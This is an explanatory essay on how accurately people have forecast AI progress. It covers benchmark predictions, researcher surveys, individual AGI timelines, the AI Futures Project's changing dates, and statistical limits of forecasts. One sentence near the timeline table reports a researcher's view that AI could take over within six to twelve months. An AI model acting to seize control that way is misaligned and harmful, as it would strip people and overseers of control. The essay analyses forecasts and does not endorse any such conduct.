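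Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the olympiad by 2025, which it did, and experts gave it 8.6%. That alone proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results weren't independent, because faster progress in AI generally would raise every score, but the superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI.

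They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Earlier reviews found a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But the journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author found that language models surprised both researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. An analysis on the foundation Open Philanthropy's website found that users of Metaculus, a site where anyone can make forecasts, had underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

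People who expect rapid progress have predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%). Even this group underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

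### Todd's scorecard

The most recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers the eighteen months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still predicted progress that was too slow.

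| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it goes to 8% and then 16%, though it is natural to expect 6% after 4%.

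Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In December 2024, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem that hard was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, AI solved the problem of whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. According to 新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！* (2026), roughly 10,000 copies of an OpenAI model worked on it for 88 hours and showed that it can, if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to check the proof in Lean. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder calls frontier AI superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

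Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. So in recent years people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money it would earn, but not how quickly it would change the wider economy.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI changed little for years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2040–2050. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022* (2022) reported later dates from the group's own surveys, 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a date of 2060 from people surveyed for the first time in 2019. But respondents from the 2016 survey who were asked again moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

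The large change came in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 survey, which produced the 2054 estimate for mathematics, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

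But the researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Respondents probably pictured different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations", and nobody knows which answer is closer to what they believe.

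The method of averaging matters too. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, explains that both steps require judgement. In an extreme example, if half the respondents are certain that AI will arrive in 2035 and the other half are certain of 2100, the average probability is 50% in every year from 2035 to 2099. If one person changed sides, the year in which the average first passes 50% could move by 65 years.

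*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts reports in the *FAQ* on its methods that 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part. It found some evidence of the opposite bias, toward later dates, because researchers who had studied in Asia tended to expect human-level AI sooner but were less likely to reply. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

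Researchers' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in summer 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Company staff see unreleased models, so they may know more. But people who already expected fast progress may have been keener to join those companies.

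### Expert panels and individual forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier. Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts and the public do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters' median date for AI beating a standard set by superforecasters is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

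The panel has also had trouble with wording. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report that misread one question. The question asked people to predict what others would later judge to have happened, not how likely they themselves thought it was.

Several people who follow frontier AI closely now give much earlier dates than the researchers in the surveys. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported a forecast by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and in November, Digg reported one by his fellow co-founder Shane Legg. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews several of the other forecasts and gives his own in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

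| Forecaster and date | What they mean | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | superintelligence | by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
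| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Patel cited the fluid proof as evidence for his new date, according to 新智元. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is more alarmed than anyone in the table. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

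Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. AI could match most people at ordinary cognitive tasks in 2027 and the best experts in 2030, but take until the 2040s to do every physical job cheaply. In that case, Legg, Patel and the surveyed researchers would all have been about right.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its forecasters thought that was roughly the most likely year, though their median was later. Their dates then moved later before moving earlier again. The table shows their median dates for an automated coder, using figures from Kokotajlo and colleagues and from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

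| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none until after October 2070.

One of the project's August methods takes how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speedup needed for an automated coder at 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

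The answer depends on a starting point that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 to be about the lowest plausible figure. At that figure, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take 8.9 doublings and put the date in spring 2030. A longer doubling time would make the date later.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of its arriving by the end of 2028. Extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, as METR's figures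 imply. The date was later when they kept only those futures in which the speed-up had also been smaller in May.

Before METR's report, the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. A surprise like that could mean that the model was wrong, but it could also mean that the measurement was. Suppose that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real becomes

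(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

That is a big increase, but it leaves a 75% chance that the speed-up is smaller. Keeping only the futures that match METR's figures amounts to treating those figures as certain. Lifland and colleagues also used other methods, but several of those use data from Anthropic too.

The project has also graded its original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and by August they put the figure at 70–90%. Naam looked instead at everyday work inside OpenAI and found that the scenario's time horizons were 111 times too long there. The scenario has therefore done well on benchmarks and revenue but badly on the measure that may matter most for automating research.

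### Are people changing their minds too quickly?

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them and now considers superintelligence in 2027 unlikely, partly because METR studied only the automation of AI research. Tadepalli calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". Some wrote that METR's report made them feel physically ill. If that report should bring people's forecasts forward, OpenAI's more modest survey of its researchers and Google's success in catching up should push them back a little.

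Tadepalli also suspects that the way a question was asked inflated the speed-ups Anthropic's staff reported. Someone might say that AI makes them 12 times as productive but hesitate to say that it makes them 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that people should have changed their minds months ago, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving. But he also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

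A consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecast will change next, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. This is only weak evidence that it reacts too little to news, since three changes in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. Todd's review covers many forecasters and measures, so it is better evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI. But it mostly concerns benchmarks and revenue, which makes it weaker evidence that forecast dates for AI that can do everything are too late.

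### How much weight the forecasts can bear

When several well-informed people give similar dates, it is tempting to treat each as separate confirmation. Suppose ten forecasters typically miss by four years. If their errors are independent, their average should typically miss by only 4/√10 ≈ 1.3 years. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will miss by

4 × √(0.8 + 0.2/10) ≈ 3.6 years,

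which is hardly better than asking one person.

The November forecasts probably have highly correlated errors, since many of the forecasters were responding to the same METR report and mathematical proofs. Forecasters also listen to each other. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly out of respect for Lifland's opinion. In *Do confident short timelines make sense*, a researcher admits to thinking superintelligence is decades away after talking with some colleagues, but less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo.

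Incentives could also bias the forecasts. Company leaders need investors to believe in rapid progress, and the AI Futures Project cites its predicted dates when arguing for a pause. But in Todd's review, the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, so a forecaster's incentives are a reason to check their record, not enough reason to dismiss the forecast.

Those records are short. Todd's eighteen months fell in a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look skilled. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

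A better test will come in 2030, when the institute can score many more of its tournament questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* reports that in 2022 the superforecasters saw a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.
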